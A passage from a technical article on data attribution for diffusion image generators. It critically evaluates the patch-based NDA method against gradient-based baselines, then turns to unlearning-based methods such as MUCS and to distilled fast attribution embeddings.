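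Keeping only the 100 largest weights per image discards some of the credit, especially when strong noise makes the weights more even. A training image 32 pixels wide contains 1,024 patches, so its top 100 hold about a tenth of its credit if the weights are nearly equal, but nearly all of it if a few patches dominate. The noisier steps therefore count for less in the final average.

The choice of steps also fits the theory. Under the noise schedule of the original diffusion models, steps 100 to 500 correspond to noise levels of about 0.34 to 3.4 on the scale Niedoba and colleagues used. At these noise levels, networks depart from the ideal score function, and patches predict their behaviour better than whole images do.

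NDA adds new noise to the finished image because it cannot recover the series of noisy images that the sampler produced while generating the query. Recovering them requires both the model and the starting noise.

### Why strong noise carries little information

Suppose there are only three training patches, at squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 from a query patch. With a noise variance of 0.2, their exponentials are $e^{-0.25} = 0.779$, $e^{-0.75} = 0.472$ and $e^{-2.5} = 0.082$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.333, gives the weights in the second column.

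| Squared distance | Weight at variance 0.2 | Weight at variance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

At a variance of 0.2, the closest patch gets more than nine times the weight of the farthest, but at 0.8 it gets less than twice the farthest patch's weight. As the variance grows, the softmax approaches an equal split, which would give every training image the same score.

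The example holds the distances fixed, but noise in the query also makes the distances themselves less reliable. Let $D$ be the distance between a clean query patch and a training patch, and compare that training patch with a perfect match. The logarithm of the ratio between their weights has an average of $\bar\alpha_t D^2 / 2v_t$ and a standard deviation of $D\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t / v_t}$. Dividing the first by the second shows how clearly the perfect match stands out from the noise:

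$$\frac{D}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{v_t}}$$

A colour patch 7 pixels wide has 147 values. If these range from −1 to 1 and two patches typically differ by 0.3 at each value, the distance $D$ between them is about 3.6. At step 100, the perfect match stands out by about 5.4 standard deviations, so noise almost never hides it. At step 500, it stands out by only 0.5, so the worse patch often gets the higher weight.

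This also explains why wider patches work better at noisier steps. A patch 21 pixels wide has nine times as many values, which makes $D$ three times as large if the typical difference stays the same. The match at step 500 then stands out by about 1.6 standard deviations. However, wider patches take more computation to compare, and close matches to them are harder to find in the training set. NDA stops at step 500 because Zhao and colleagues found that noisier steps added little or made the scores slightly worse.

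### A weight is not the effect of a removal

Even if the patch theory were exactly right, NDA's weights would not equal counterfactual influence. They measure how much a training patch contributes to an average, whereas influence depends on how far the average moves without it. If a patch has weight $w$ and centre value $u_0$, and the average of all the centre values is $\mu$, removing the patch changes the average by

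$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,(\mu - u_0)$$

In the three-patch example at a variance of 0.2, suppose the two closest patches have bright centres, with a value of 0.9, and the farthest has a dark one, with a value of 0.1. The average is about 0.85. Removing the closest patch lowers it by only 0.07, to 0.78, because the second patch supplies the same brightness. Removing the farthest patch raises it by 0.05, to 0.90, although that patch has less than a ninth of the closest patch's weight.

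NDA leaves out the second factor in the formula, so it gives full credit to patches with good substitutes. Duplicates of a training image still split the credit, because they share one softmax. This is closer to how Shapley values treat two identical photographs than to how leave-one-out retraining treats them. The example covers only one denoising step, and retraining could also change how the network combines patches.

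### Convolution saves memory

Comparing every query patch with every training patch is simple, but cutting out and storing all the training patches first wastes memory. Neighbouring patches overlap, so if patches are $P$ pixels wide, each pixel is stored up to $P^2$ times. The 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 take up about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Their patches take up about 30 gigabytes when they are 7 pixels wide, and about 270 gigabytes when they are 21 pixels wide.

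Zhao and colleagues avoid this by expanding the squared distance between a noisy query patch $x$ and a shrunken training patch:

$$\lVert x - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\langle x, u\rangle + \bar\alpha_t\lVert u\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every training patch, and the last does not depend on the query. Only the middle term, the inner product of the two patches, needs a new calculation for each pair. Sliding the query patch across a training image and taking the inner product at each position is a convolution, which graphics processors do very efficiently. The program reads pixels directly from the original images, so it never has to cut out the training patches.

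The memory this needs depends on how many query patches the program handles at once, not on the patch width. Each query patch produces one number for each of the 51.2 million training patches, which takes about 0.2 gigabytes. Handling 16 query patches at a time takes about 3.3 gigabytes.

### The computation remains large

Convolution saves memory, but the number of multiplications stays the same. For a colour query 32 pixels wide, patches 7 pixels wide and 50,000 training images, one noise step requires

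$$\underbrace{1{,}024}_{\text{query patches}} \times \underbrace{51{,}200{,}000}_{\text{training patches}} \times \underbrace{147}_{\text{values per patch}} \approx 7.7 \text{ trillion}$$

multiplications, each followed by an addition. Patches 21 pixels wide need nine times as many. With the five patch widths that worked best on CIFAR-2, a query against all of CIFAR-10 would take about 163 trillion, before counting the half-resolution comparison. That is manageable on a modern graphics processor, which can do tens of trillions per second.

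Larger images are the main difficulty, because the work grows with the fourth power of the image width. Doubling the width quadruples both the number of query patches and the number of patches in each training image. Compared with 32-pixel images, the work is 16 times as much at 64 pixels and about 65,000 times as much at 512 pixels, a common size for text-to-image generators, even if the patches stay 7 pixels wide. If the patches grow in proportion to the image, the work grows with the sixth power of the width. Niedoba and colleagues left the any-position formula out of their 64-pixel comparisons in 2026, partly because of the computation it requires.

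With a stored index of 512-number embeddings, comparing a query with 50,000 images takes about 26 million multiplications, about 300,000 times fewer than one noise step of NDA. The width of the picture affects only the single encoder pass. Search software can also skip most of the collection, which helps searches using Wang and colleagues' distilled embeddings finish in seconds. But NDA needs almost no preparation, so it suits a few queries about a small collection better than a constant stream of them.

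One plausible way to reduce the computation is to compare patches only at matching positions. This would divide the work by 1,024 for images 32 pixels wide and make it grow with the square of the width. It might even improve the scores for aligned faces, since the same-position theory better fits a U-Net trained on faces. It would probably work less well for ordinary photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere.

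The other approach is to search for the training images that matter and ignore the rest. In *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that fewer images have a real effect on the denoising formula as the noise falls. By searching for those images at each step, they generated pictures of animal faces 71 times faster than with a full scan, with equal or better results. The same search could speed up NDA at its less noisy steps. But an attribution method may need the thousands of tiny weights that a generator can ignore without changing the picture, either to rank the less important images or to predict what happens when half the training set is missing.

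## How accurate is the patch-based method?

Zhao and colleagues compared NDA's scores with the behaviour of retrained models, using both the LDS and a removal test. They followed the design of Zheng and colleagues and used three training sets: the 5,000 photographs of cars and horses in CIFAR-2, the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, and 5,000 face photographs from CelebA, cropped and shrunk to 64 pixels across. The generators were U-Nets that work directly on pixels and take no caption or class label.

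The LDS used 2,000 queries for each training set. Half were pictures the generator had made, and half were validation images, which are real photographs it had not trained on. Real photographs can be queries because the LDS only requires the model's loss on them.

### NDA against similarity and gradients

The table gives LDS values for the generated pictures. The last two rows come from Zheng and colleagues. The other rows appear in both papers, except for NDA's own row.

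| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity (cosine) | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.044 or −0.044 |
| CLIP similarity (cosine) | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| NDA | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| TRAK, 10 noise levels | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| D-TRAK, 10 noise levels | 0.188 | 0.111 | 0.168 |
| TRAK, 100 noise levels | 0.159 | 0.103 | 0.147 |
| D-TRAK, 100 noise levels | 0.257 | 0.161 | 0.215 |

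NDA scored four to five times as high as CLIP similarity. Although it never uses the generator, it also beat methods that compare gradients without correcting for curvature, which reached at most 0.040 on CIFAR-2 and 0.052 on CelebA. On CIFAR-2, it beat the 0.128 scored by datamodels that Zheng and colleagues fitted to 512 retrained models.

How NDA compares with the better gradient-based methods depends on how much computation those methods use. Zhao and colleagues listed TRAK and D-TRAK figures only for 10 noise levels. With 100 noise levels, TRAK ties with NDA on CIFAR-2 and beats it slightly on CelebA and clearly on CIFAR-10. NDA's score is 67% to 85% of D-TRAK's when D-TRAK uses 10 noise levels, but 46% to 65% when it uses 100. Using 10 levels makes sense when comparing methods that use little computation, since D-TRAK then needs a tenth of the gradients. But the preprint's abstract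 describes NDA as "closely matching gradient-based approaches", and that claim requires a comparison with the 100-level versions.

The preprint also cites DAS and K-FAC influence but tests neither. The benchmark used for DAS seems equivalent to the preprint's, since TRAK and D-TRAK got the same scores on both. There, DAS scored about twice as high as NDA did on CIFAR-2 and three times as high on CIFAR-10. K-FAC influence beat D-TRAK by a similar margin on its own benchmark, so it would probably score well above NDA too.

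Part of NDA's lead over CLIP similarity may also come from the scale of its scores, as part of FrED's did. NDA's softmax, like FrED's tenth power, gives close matches far more credit than loose ones. The CLIP baseline used plain similarities, so we cannot tell from the LDS how much of NDA's lead comes from finding better images.

The preprint's table seems to contain a few copying errors. Zheng and colleagues give −0.044 for pixel similarity on generated faces, but the preprint gives 0.044. For four of the weaker gradient baselines on CIFAR-10, the preprint lists Zheng and colleagues' results for validation images as results for generated images. All these values are close to zero, so correcting them would not change the order of the main methods.

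### What these correlations mean for one picture

Suppose someone trains two models on two random halves of CIFAR-2 and wants to know which will fit a given generated picture better. NDA's prediction is the half with the higher total score. If predictions and measurements follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of $\rho$ means that this prediction is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

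That is about 55% at NDA's score of 0.159, compared with 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 it is 52.5%. D-TRAK, which uses gradients, reaches about 59% on CIFAR-2 with 100 noise levels, so it is not reliable for this purpose either.

Noise in the retrained models probably accounts for some of the shortfall, but not most of it, as each measurement averages only three training runs. On the similar benchmark of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, a single retrained model scored nearly twice as high as the best attribution method on both CIFAR sets, so even the best method missed much of what could be predicted.

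The test also can't show which individual pictures NDA scores accurately. With 64 subsets, the correlation between two unrelated rankings varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{63}$, or about 0.126, so an LDS of 0.159 for a single picture is well within the range of chance. The average over 1,000 pictures is much more certain, with an error of about 0.005 on CIFAR-2, but it could come from slightly useful scores for every picture or from good scores for some and worthless scores for the rest.

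However, the effect of training on a random half of the data is hard to predict. Each half contains about half of the images that matter, so the models differ little in how well they fit the query. A method could rank the most important images well and still predict these small differences badly, so targeted deletions are also worth looking at.

### Deleting the images that NDA ranks highest

For the removal test, Zhao and colleagues generated 60 pictures with the CIFAR-2 model and 60 with the CelebA model. For each picture, they deleted the 1,000 training images that a method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch and regenerated the picture from the same seed. They measured the change by pixel distance, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, and by CLIP similarity, which compares the embeddings of the old and new pictures. A larger change gives a higher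 pixel distance and a lower CLIP similarity.

The table gives medians. Its last two rows come from Zheng and colleagues, who ran the same kind of test earlier, with gradients at 100 noise levels.

| Images deleted by | Pixel distance, CIFAR-2 | Pixel distance, CelebA | CLIP similarity, CIFAR-2 | CLIP similarity, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 6.68 | 10.30 | – | – |
| NDA | 8.43 | 14.38 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
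| D-TRAK | 7.68 | 13.18 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| TRAK (earlier run) | 5.90 | 11.02 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| D-TRAK (earlier run) | 8.97 | 15.07 | 0.881 | 0.896 |

The comparison with CLIP similarity is the most useful result here. A removal test uses only the order of the images, so the scale of the scores can't help NDA. Deleting the images NDA selected still changed the pixels 26% more than deleting CLIP's selections on CIFAR-2, and 40% more on CelebA. The images NDA finds are therefore more influential than those found by CLIP similarity, though the gap is much smaller than the gap in LDS.

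The distances are larger on CelebA at least partly because its pictures are larger. A 64-pixel picture has four times as many values as a 32-pixel one, which doubles the distance for the same average difference. Dividing by the square root of the number of values shows that NDA's deletions changed each value by about 0.15 on CIFAR-2 and 0.13 on CelebA, if both used the same pixel scale.

NDA also beat D-TRAK on pixel distance, but that result is less certain. In the earlier run, D-TRAK produced larger changes than NDA on all four measures. The two studies trained different models and may have used different pictures, so their medians are not strictly comparable. But if Zhao and colleagues again gave D-TRAK only 10 noise levels, that would explain why it did worse in their test.

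The deletions were also very large. Each removed 1,000 images, which is 20% of either training set and ten times the share that Serrà and colleagues delete for each query. CIFAR-2 has only two classes, so deleting 1,000 cars would remove around 40% of all the cars and leave many more horses than cars. In one of the preprint's examples, a generated car stayed a car when the deleted images were selected at random or by CLIP, but turned into a mixture of car and horse when they were selected by NDA or D-TRAK. Part of the measured change may therefore come from shifting the balance between classes.

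CLIP similarity is a rough control for this. It should easily distinguish cars from horses, so most of the images deleted using it probably also came from the query's class, yet deleting them had less effect than deleting those chosen by NDA. A better control would delete 1,000 random images from the query's class. Retraining separately for each query does avoid the pooling that weakens the test used by Serrà and colleagues.

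### Why the two tests rank the methods differently

D-TRAK has the higher LDS, but deleting the training images that NDA picks changes the pixels more. The results disagree partly because the LDS here is based on the denoising loss on the original picture, while the removal test looks at the new picture. Liu and colleagues argue that removing a training image changes a generated picture mainly by changing the score function along the path from noise to image. NDA's weights are shares of an idealised score function, so they might predict changes in the picture better than changes in the loss. The experiment behind DAS had already shown only a weak link between these two kinds of change.

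The tests also use different parts of the ranking. The LDS adds up scores for about half of the training images each time, including thousands that have little influence. NDA keeps only 100 patches per image, which discards much of the credit from weak matches. This may make its totals for random halves less accurate without affecting the top 1,000 images.

The choice of distance probably matters too. NDA selects patches with similar colours and edges, so deleting its selections should affect the pixels most directly. D-TRAK was 0.01 ahead on CLIP similarity, which responds more to the subject of a picture, but over 60 pictures that difference could easily be chance.

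### How much the settings matter

NDA has no trained parameters, but it has many settings. Zhao and colleagues chose them by testing different values and keeping those with the highest LDS on the validation images. They published these comparisons for CIFAR-2 and CelebA.

The tests covered patches from 3 to 21 pixels wide, at one noise step at a time. At steps 100 to 300, the same widths worked best on CelebA and CIFAR-2. At steps 400 and 500, the best widths on CelebA were 11 and 13 pixels, compared with 21 on CIFAR-2. A 21-pixel patch spans about two-thirds of the width of a CIFAR picture, while a 13-pixel patch spans only a fifth of the width of a CelebA picture. The best width at the noisier steps therefore does not simply grow with image size. Since 21 pixels was the largest width tested, a wider patch might do better on CIFAR-2.

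At step 600 and above, the LDS dropped sharply for every patch width. Including those steps in the average lowered the LDS much less than using them alone. On CIFAR-2, the combined LDS peaked when the last step was about 400 and fell by around 0.005 when the last step was 600 or later. On CelebA, it levelled off between 400 and 500. Stopping at 500 was a compromise between the two datasets.

The number of patches used per training image also affected accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tried keeping between 1 and 500 of the largest weights, and 100 generally worked best on both datasets, although a CelebA image contains 4,096 patches and a CIFAR image only 1,024. They also tried five mixing weights at each step for blending the full-resolution and half-resolution comparisons. Blending improved the LDS, especially at the less noisy steps.

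The patch-based method involves choosing a patch width for each of five steps at two resolutions, plus the mixing weights, the number of patches and the last step. Each choice relied on the 192 retrained models used to compute the LDS, so someone who has only a generated picture and a training set could not repeat this process.

Zheng and colleagues tuned D-TRAK in the same way, trying 27 values of the damping constant and reporting the highest LDS, so this tuning does not make the comparison unfair. NDA faced a slightly harder test in one respect, because its settings were chosen on validation images and then used unchanged on generated ones. From validation to generated images, NDA's LDS fell by 36% on CIFAR-2, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 18% on CelebA, compared with 30%, 25% and 26% for D-TRAK. NDA's settings therefore don't seem to depend much on the images used to choose them, although the LDS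 for both sets of images relied on the same retrained models.

The evidence that NDA works on a new collection without tuning is mixed. At low noise, where the steps contribute most to the scores, the same widths worked for cars, horses and faces. But NDA fell from 85% of D-TRAK's score on CIFAR-2 to 67% on CIFAR-10. If it reused its CIFAR-2 settings on CIFAR-10, as the published comparisons suggest, the lack of tuning may explain the drop. The drop could also come from CIFAR-10 having ten times as many training images and five times as many classes.

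A larger training set makes attribution harder for every method in the table. Dai and Gifford found that removing a single example matters less as the dataset grows. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports that the effect of removal also shrank when a constant share of the data was removed each time. Computing the LDS also involves removing a constant share, so a similar decline may leave less for any method to detect on CIFAR-10.

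Zheng and colleagues suggest tuning their damping constant for a new collection on a smaller benchmark or by inspecting the retrieved images. Either approach could work for NDA's settings, but inspecting the images would favour settings that yield lookalikes.

### Claims beyond the tests

Zhao and colleagues wrote in the preprint that NDA's scores stay consistent across a variety of architectures and training methods. The scores cannot vary with the model, since NDA never uses it, but they may be more accurate for some models than for others. The preprint's experiments do not test this, because all the generators follow the same U-Net design and nearly the same training recipe. The CelebA model is larger, with 118.8 million parameters instead of 35.7 million, but it trained on different images, so comparing it with the CIFAR models cannot isolate the effect of size.

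The claim has some indirect support, since Niedoba and colleagues found that U-Nets and transformers trained on CIFAR-10 make similar errors. But Levine and Weiss found that changing a U-Net's depth can determine whether it copies its training images. Testing the claim directly would require retraining several kinds of model on the same random halves and calculating the LDS of one fixed set of NDA scores for each kind.

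The preprint also shows each query's "opponents", which it defines as training images with negative influence. NDA's scores can't be negative, so the opponents it shows for NDA are the images with the lowest scores. Zhao and colleagues note that these look less like the query than CLIP's opponents do, which is expected because a method that scores images by resemblance always ranks the least similar ones last. The lack of negative scores may not reduce accuracy much in practice, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that deleting groups of images nearly always raised the loss.

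NDA can also show which patches of a training image matched which parts of the query. This is more informative than a single similarity score, and it lets a person check why an image ranked highly. But NDA selects the highlighted patches for their similarity, so their resemblance is not further evidence of influence.

None of the preprint's experiments used latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion, in which the model removes noise from a compressed version of the image. Zheng and colleagues did include a latent diffusion model in their benchmark, and fine-tuned it on paintings 256 pixels wide. Comparing patches of the paintings themselves would take about 4,000 times as much computation per training image as on CIFAR, even with patches of the same size. Comparing patches of the compressed versions, which are only 32 values wide, would take far less. It is unclear whether this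 would work, because the patch theory describes a model trained from scratch on the images being compared, and this model had already been trained on a huge collection of other images.

Zhao and colleagues narrowed their claims in the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They dropped the claim that NDA closely matches gradient-based methods, and now say that it performs best among the methods they evaluated that do not use the target model's parameters or gradients. They also replaced the claim that it reveals relationships "independent of any specific model" with a reference to matches between patches. A summary for general readers adds that the scores are estimates of influence and not proof that a model used the data. These claims fit the preprint's results much better. Neither the conference abstract nor the summary mentions tests on latent diffusion or a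 comparison with DAS or K-FAC influence.

Two later studies by other groups did not test NDA. Liu and colleagues used CLIP and DINO as their only baselines that do not need the generator. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that traces a single aspect of a picture, such as its shape or colour, and compared it with five gradient-based methods in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*. It would be useful to evaluate NDA next with the removal test that Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, because the test deletes only 2% of the images for each query and already has results for CLIP similarity and strong gradient-based methods.

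## Can forward passes replace gradients when the model is available?

NDA never uses the generator, but someone who has it can run forward passes on any image. Two methods use forward passes instead of computing gradients for the whole training set. Mirrored unlearning makes a copy of the model forget the query, then uses forward passes to find the training images that the copy fits worse than the original does. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce a slow method's rankings, so new queries need only forward passes.

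### Why forget the query?

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a particular example. The obvious way to use it for attribution is to unlearn one training image, measure how much worse the model fits the query, and repeat this for every training image. In 2024 Wang and colleagues needed about 2 minutes to unlearn one image from a model trained on MSCOCO. At that rate, unlearning all 118,287 images in turn would take more than five months.

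They reversed the roles instead, unlearning the query once and then measuring how much the loss rose on each training photograph. The photographs whose loss rose most got the highest scores.

The reversal works, to a first approximation, because the influence function, $\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\ell(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x_j)$, is symmetric in the query $q$ and the training image $x_j$. Wang and colleagues show that if the model unlearns the query in one very small step, the loss on $x_j$ changes by an amount proportional to this expression.

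In the earlier example, which fitted a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best $\theta$ is 4. To forget a query of 5, $\theta$ has to move away from 5, and a step of one quarter of the gradient takes it to 3.75. The table compares three ways of scoring each training number.

| Training number | Influence function | Its own loss change after forgetting 5 | Query's loss change after removing it and refitting |
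|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.72 | −0.50 |

All three columns rank the numbers in the same order. Only 10 pulls the average towards the query, so removing it increases the error on the query, and it is also the only number that the model fits worse after forgetting 5. The estimated effect sizes are less reliable, since actually removing 10 has more than twice the effect that either estimate predicts.

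In a neural network, the symmetry holds only roughly, because the step needed to make the model forget a picture is not very small. Serrà and colleagues accept that a rise in the loss on a training image does not prove that the image helped cause the picture. They rely on experiments from 2024 in which the two effects were correlated. Mirrored unlearning therefore needs the same retraining tests as any other approximation.

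### The first methods

Two groups published methods based on this idea in 2024. Ko and colleagues called theirs Forward-INF. As Serrà and colleagues describe it, it adjusts the parameters to increase the loss on the query (gradient ascent), then compares the losses on the training images before and after.

Plain gradient ascent does not protect the rest of what the model has learned. Parameters that matter to the query also matter to other pictures, so the model can get worse at everything, and the loss may then rise on training images that have little to do with the query. When Wang and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent on MSCOCO, deleting the 4,000 photographs it ranked highest and retraining raised the loss on the query by 0.0035, the same as random deletions did.

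Their own method, attribution by unlearning, adds a penalty for moving parameters that the training set depends on:

$$-\ell(\theta, q) + \frac{N}{2}\,(\theta-\theta^*)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original parameters, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which takes the place of the Hessian. The second term estimates how much the total loss on the training set would rise. Wang and colleagues kept only the diagonal of $F$, which needs one number per parameter. The update is then

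$$\theta = \theta^* + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, q)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Parameters that the training images depend on heavily have large entries in $F$, so they move less.

Wang and colleagues also updated only the small set of layers that match words in the caption to parts of the picture. With 4,000 photographs deleted, the loss rose by 0.0098, compared with 0.0084 when they updated every parameter. To trace one object in a picture, such as a motorcycle beside a stop sign, they made the model forget only the pixels inside a box around it.

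In the retraining tests described earlier, the method matched D-TRAK on loss but not on pixels. Deleting the 500 photographs the method ranked highest raised the loss by 0.0056, as much as deleting about 57,500 random photographs, nearly half the collection.

Wang and colleagues also tried D-TRAK's substitution, the squared size of the predicted noise, in their own method, and it made the results worse. Deleting 1,000 photographs then raised the loss by 0.0051 instead of 0.0067. The substitution therefore isn't a general improvement, which makes its success in D-TRAK harder to explain.

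Larger models needed more gradual unlearning. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on 20 customised versions of Stable Diffusion, trying to find the few images used to customise each one among 100,000 others. One step was enough on MSCOCO, but 100 small steps worked much better here. The method was about as good as tuned CLIP and DINO embeddings at finding photographs of objects, and much better at finding artworks whose style the model had copied. This fits the weakness of similarity search described earlier, because a picture can share an artwork's style without showing the same subject.

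Unlearning took 2 minutes, but measuring the loss on every training photograph took about 20 hours, longer than the 16 hours needed to train the model from scratch. By 2025 the same group had reduced the total to 2.28 hours per query on one A100 GPU.

### MUCS

Serrà and colleagues published a stronger version, MUCS (mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew), in May 2026. It changes both how the model forgets and how the method measures that forgetting.

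To keep the rest of its knowledge, the copy continues to train on ordinary training images while it forgets the query. Each update lowers

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta, x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\ell(\theta, q),\ \ell_{\text{null}}\big)\big]$$

The first average runs over training images, and $\lambda = 0.2$ sets how strongly the update makes the model forget the query. The constant $\ell_{\text{null}}$ is the loss of a network with random parameters. Once the loss on a noisy version of the query reaches $\ell_{\text{null}}$, raising it further does not improve the objective. Without this cap, gradient ascent can keep raising the loss indefinitely, which makes the model worse than an untrained one.

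Unlearning stops when the average capped loss on the query reaches 95% of the same constant, $\ell_{\text{null}}$. Images that are easier to unlearn therefore get fewer updates, whereas earlier methods used the same number of steps for every query. MUCS needs about 109 steps on average and updates only some of the layers.

MUCS then compares the original model, with parameters $\theta^*$, with the unlearned copy, $\theta'$. It prepares 100 pairs of a noise level and a noise pattern, and uses the same 100 pairs for both models and every training image. The score of image $x_i$ is

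$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\frac{\ell_j(\theta', x_i) - \ell_j(\theta^*, x_i)}{\ell_j(\theta', x_i) + \ell_j(\theta^*, x_i)}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss with noise pair $j$. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Dividing by the sum of the losses puts easy and difficult images on a similar scale. If the loss on an image rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio is 0.33, but the same increase from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a ratio of only 0.09. Without the division, images that are hard to denoise could dominate the ranking because their losses are large and change a lot.

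Matched noise matters because the loss depends heavily on which noise is added. Suppose an image's loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 across noise pairs, and unlearning raises the loss by 0.005. If each model is evaluated on its own 100 random pairs, the difference between their average losses has a standard deviation of about 0.028, almost six times the effect. If both models are evaluated on the same pairs, most of that variation cancels.

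The noise levels come from the sampler's schedule, without the last 30% of the steps. Those steps add only fine detail, and Serrà and colleagues wanted the score to reflect layout and colour.

### How well MUCS works

Serrà and colleagues used their removal test to compare MUCS with earlier methods. The table shows the AUC averaged over the four similarity measures; an AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

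| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| DINO similarity | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Forward-INF | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.624 |
| Attribution by unlearning | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

MUCS had the highest average on all three datasets. Its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant on all four similarity measures for CIFAR-10 and on three for ArtBench-10, but on only one for MSCOCO. Deleting the photographs that DINO or CLIP chose from MSCOCO changed the subject of the regenerated pictures more than deleting those MUCS chose, at least when measured with CLIP embeddings.

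The low scores of attribution by unlearning are surprising, because the method had matched D-TRAK on loss in the 2024 tests by Wang and colleagues. The model may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues got their best results by updating layers that process the caption, but the CIFAR-10 generator used by Serrà and colleagues takes no caption. Serrà and colleagues also tuned the settings of both older unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and reused those settings for the other datasets. Attribution by unlearning picked many of the same images for different queries, which suggests that in this setup it mostly found images that are sensitive to any change in the model. Its AUC of 0.548 therefore reflects how well the method transfers to a new kind of model more than its best possible performance.

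The comparison also shows that plain gradient ascent is not always useless, since Forward-INF reached 0.642 on ArtBench-10.

To find out which parts of MUCS matter, Serrà and colleagues changed one at a time on MSCOCO.

| Change to MUCS | Average AUC | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.757 | – |
| Use different noise for each measurement | 0.614 | −19.0% |
| Subtract the losses without dividing | 0.714 | −5.7% |
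| Use the noise levels from training | 0.718 | −5.3% |
| Remove the ceiling and always take 109 steps | 0.725 | −4.2% |
| Update whole transformer blocks | 0.732 | −3.3% |
| Set $\lambda$ to 0.1 | 0.733 | −3.2% |
| Set $\lambda$ to 0.3 | 0.735 | −2.9% |
| Include the last 30% of the steps | 0.746 | −1.6% |

Matched noise is by far the most important part of MUCS. Without it, MUCS loses more than half of its advantage over chance and does slightly worse than Forward-INF. The older unlearning methods measured their losses with unmatched noise, so poor measurement may explain much of their weakness, even if they made the model forget the right things. Matched noise also helped TID, but less.

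The other changes are harder to interpret because the methods differ least on MSCOCO and each AUC is computed from only 120 pictures. When Liu and colleagues later repeated the test for MUCS on MSCOCO, the standard error over six runs was 0.022, about as large as the drops near the bottom of the table. The ceiling and the stopping rule make sense in principle, but one experiment on one dataset is weak evidence of how much they help.

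Serrà and colleagues also compared which training images the methods selected for deletion. On ArtBench-10, MUCS shared 36% of its selections with D-TRAK and 20% with CLIP similarity. Methods can all do well while selecting mostly different images, so a generated image probably has more influential training images than any one method finds.

Combining their rankings might therefore help, but the results were mixed, so someone with a new dataset would not know in advance whether to expect an improvement. Adding CLIP, DINO and caption similarity to MUCS raised its average AUC on MSCOCO from 0.757 to 0.801. On CIFAR-10, where the added signals were only the two image encoders and a category label that carries no information, the AUC fell from 0.897 to 0.713.

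### The gradients that remain

MUCS still takes gradient steps for every query, but forward passes account for more than 99% of its computation. Each of its 109 steps uses 100 training images and 100 noisy copies of the query, for a total of about 22,000 forward and backward passes. It then runs the unlearned copy of the model on each of the 118,287 MSCOCO photographs with 100 noise pairs, which takes 11.8 million forward passes.

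Those forward passes are now the bottleneck. On one H100 graphics processor, MUCS took about 23 minutes per query on CIFAR-10 and 57 minutes on MSCOCO. The original model's losses don't depend on the query, so a program could store and reuse them, but each query produces a different unlearned copy that has to process the whole training set. The time grows in proportion to the size of that set, so one query over 400 million images would take months.

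### Learning an embedding from a slow method

The alternative is to run a slow method (the teacher) on some example queries and train a fast one (the student) to imitate it. In *Fast Data Attribution*, Wang and colleagues used an improved version of attribution by unlearning as the teacher. They replaced the diagonal of the Fisher matrix with an eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC approximation, which raised the loss change after 4,000 deletions from 0.0098 to 0.0107.

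They built the training data for MSCOCO in three steps:

1. Generate 5,000 pictures from captions in the collection.
2. For each picture, find the 10,000 training photographs with the most similar DINO embeddings.
3. Rank those photographs with the teacher.

This gave 50 million rankings, each of one photograph for one picture, and took 1,250 hours on A100 processors. Looking only at similar photographs avoids most of the computation, but it could miss influential ones that look different. Wang and colleagues checked this by restricting the teacher to the same shortlists in a removal test. The loss rose as much as it had without the restriction when 500 or 1,000 photographs were deleted, and about a tenth less when 4,000 were deleted. On this collection, then, nearly all the photographs that the teacher identified as most influential were among the 10,000 most similar.

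The student is a three-layer network that maps the DINO embedding of an image and the CLIP embedding of its caption to a new embedding. It never runs the generator. Training adjusts it so that the cosine similarity between the new embeddings of a picture and a photograph predicts where the teacher would rank the photograph. About one photograph in ten comes from outside the shortlist and counts as tied for last place, so that the student also learns to reject unrelated images.

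To measure agreement, Wang and colleagues treated the teacher's top 1,000 photographs as the correct answers and calculated the student's mean average precision. The result would be 1 if the student ranked all 1,000 first, and about 0.008 if it ranked the collection at random. The student scored 0.724. A version trained to predict the teacher's scores instead of their order scored 0.009, no better than chance.

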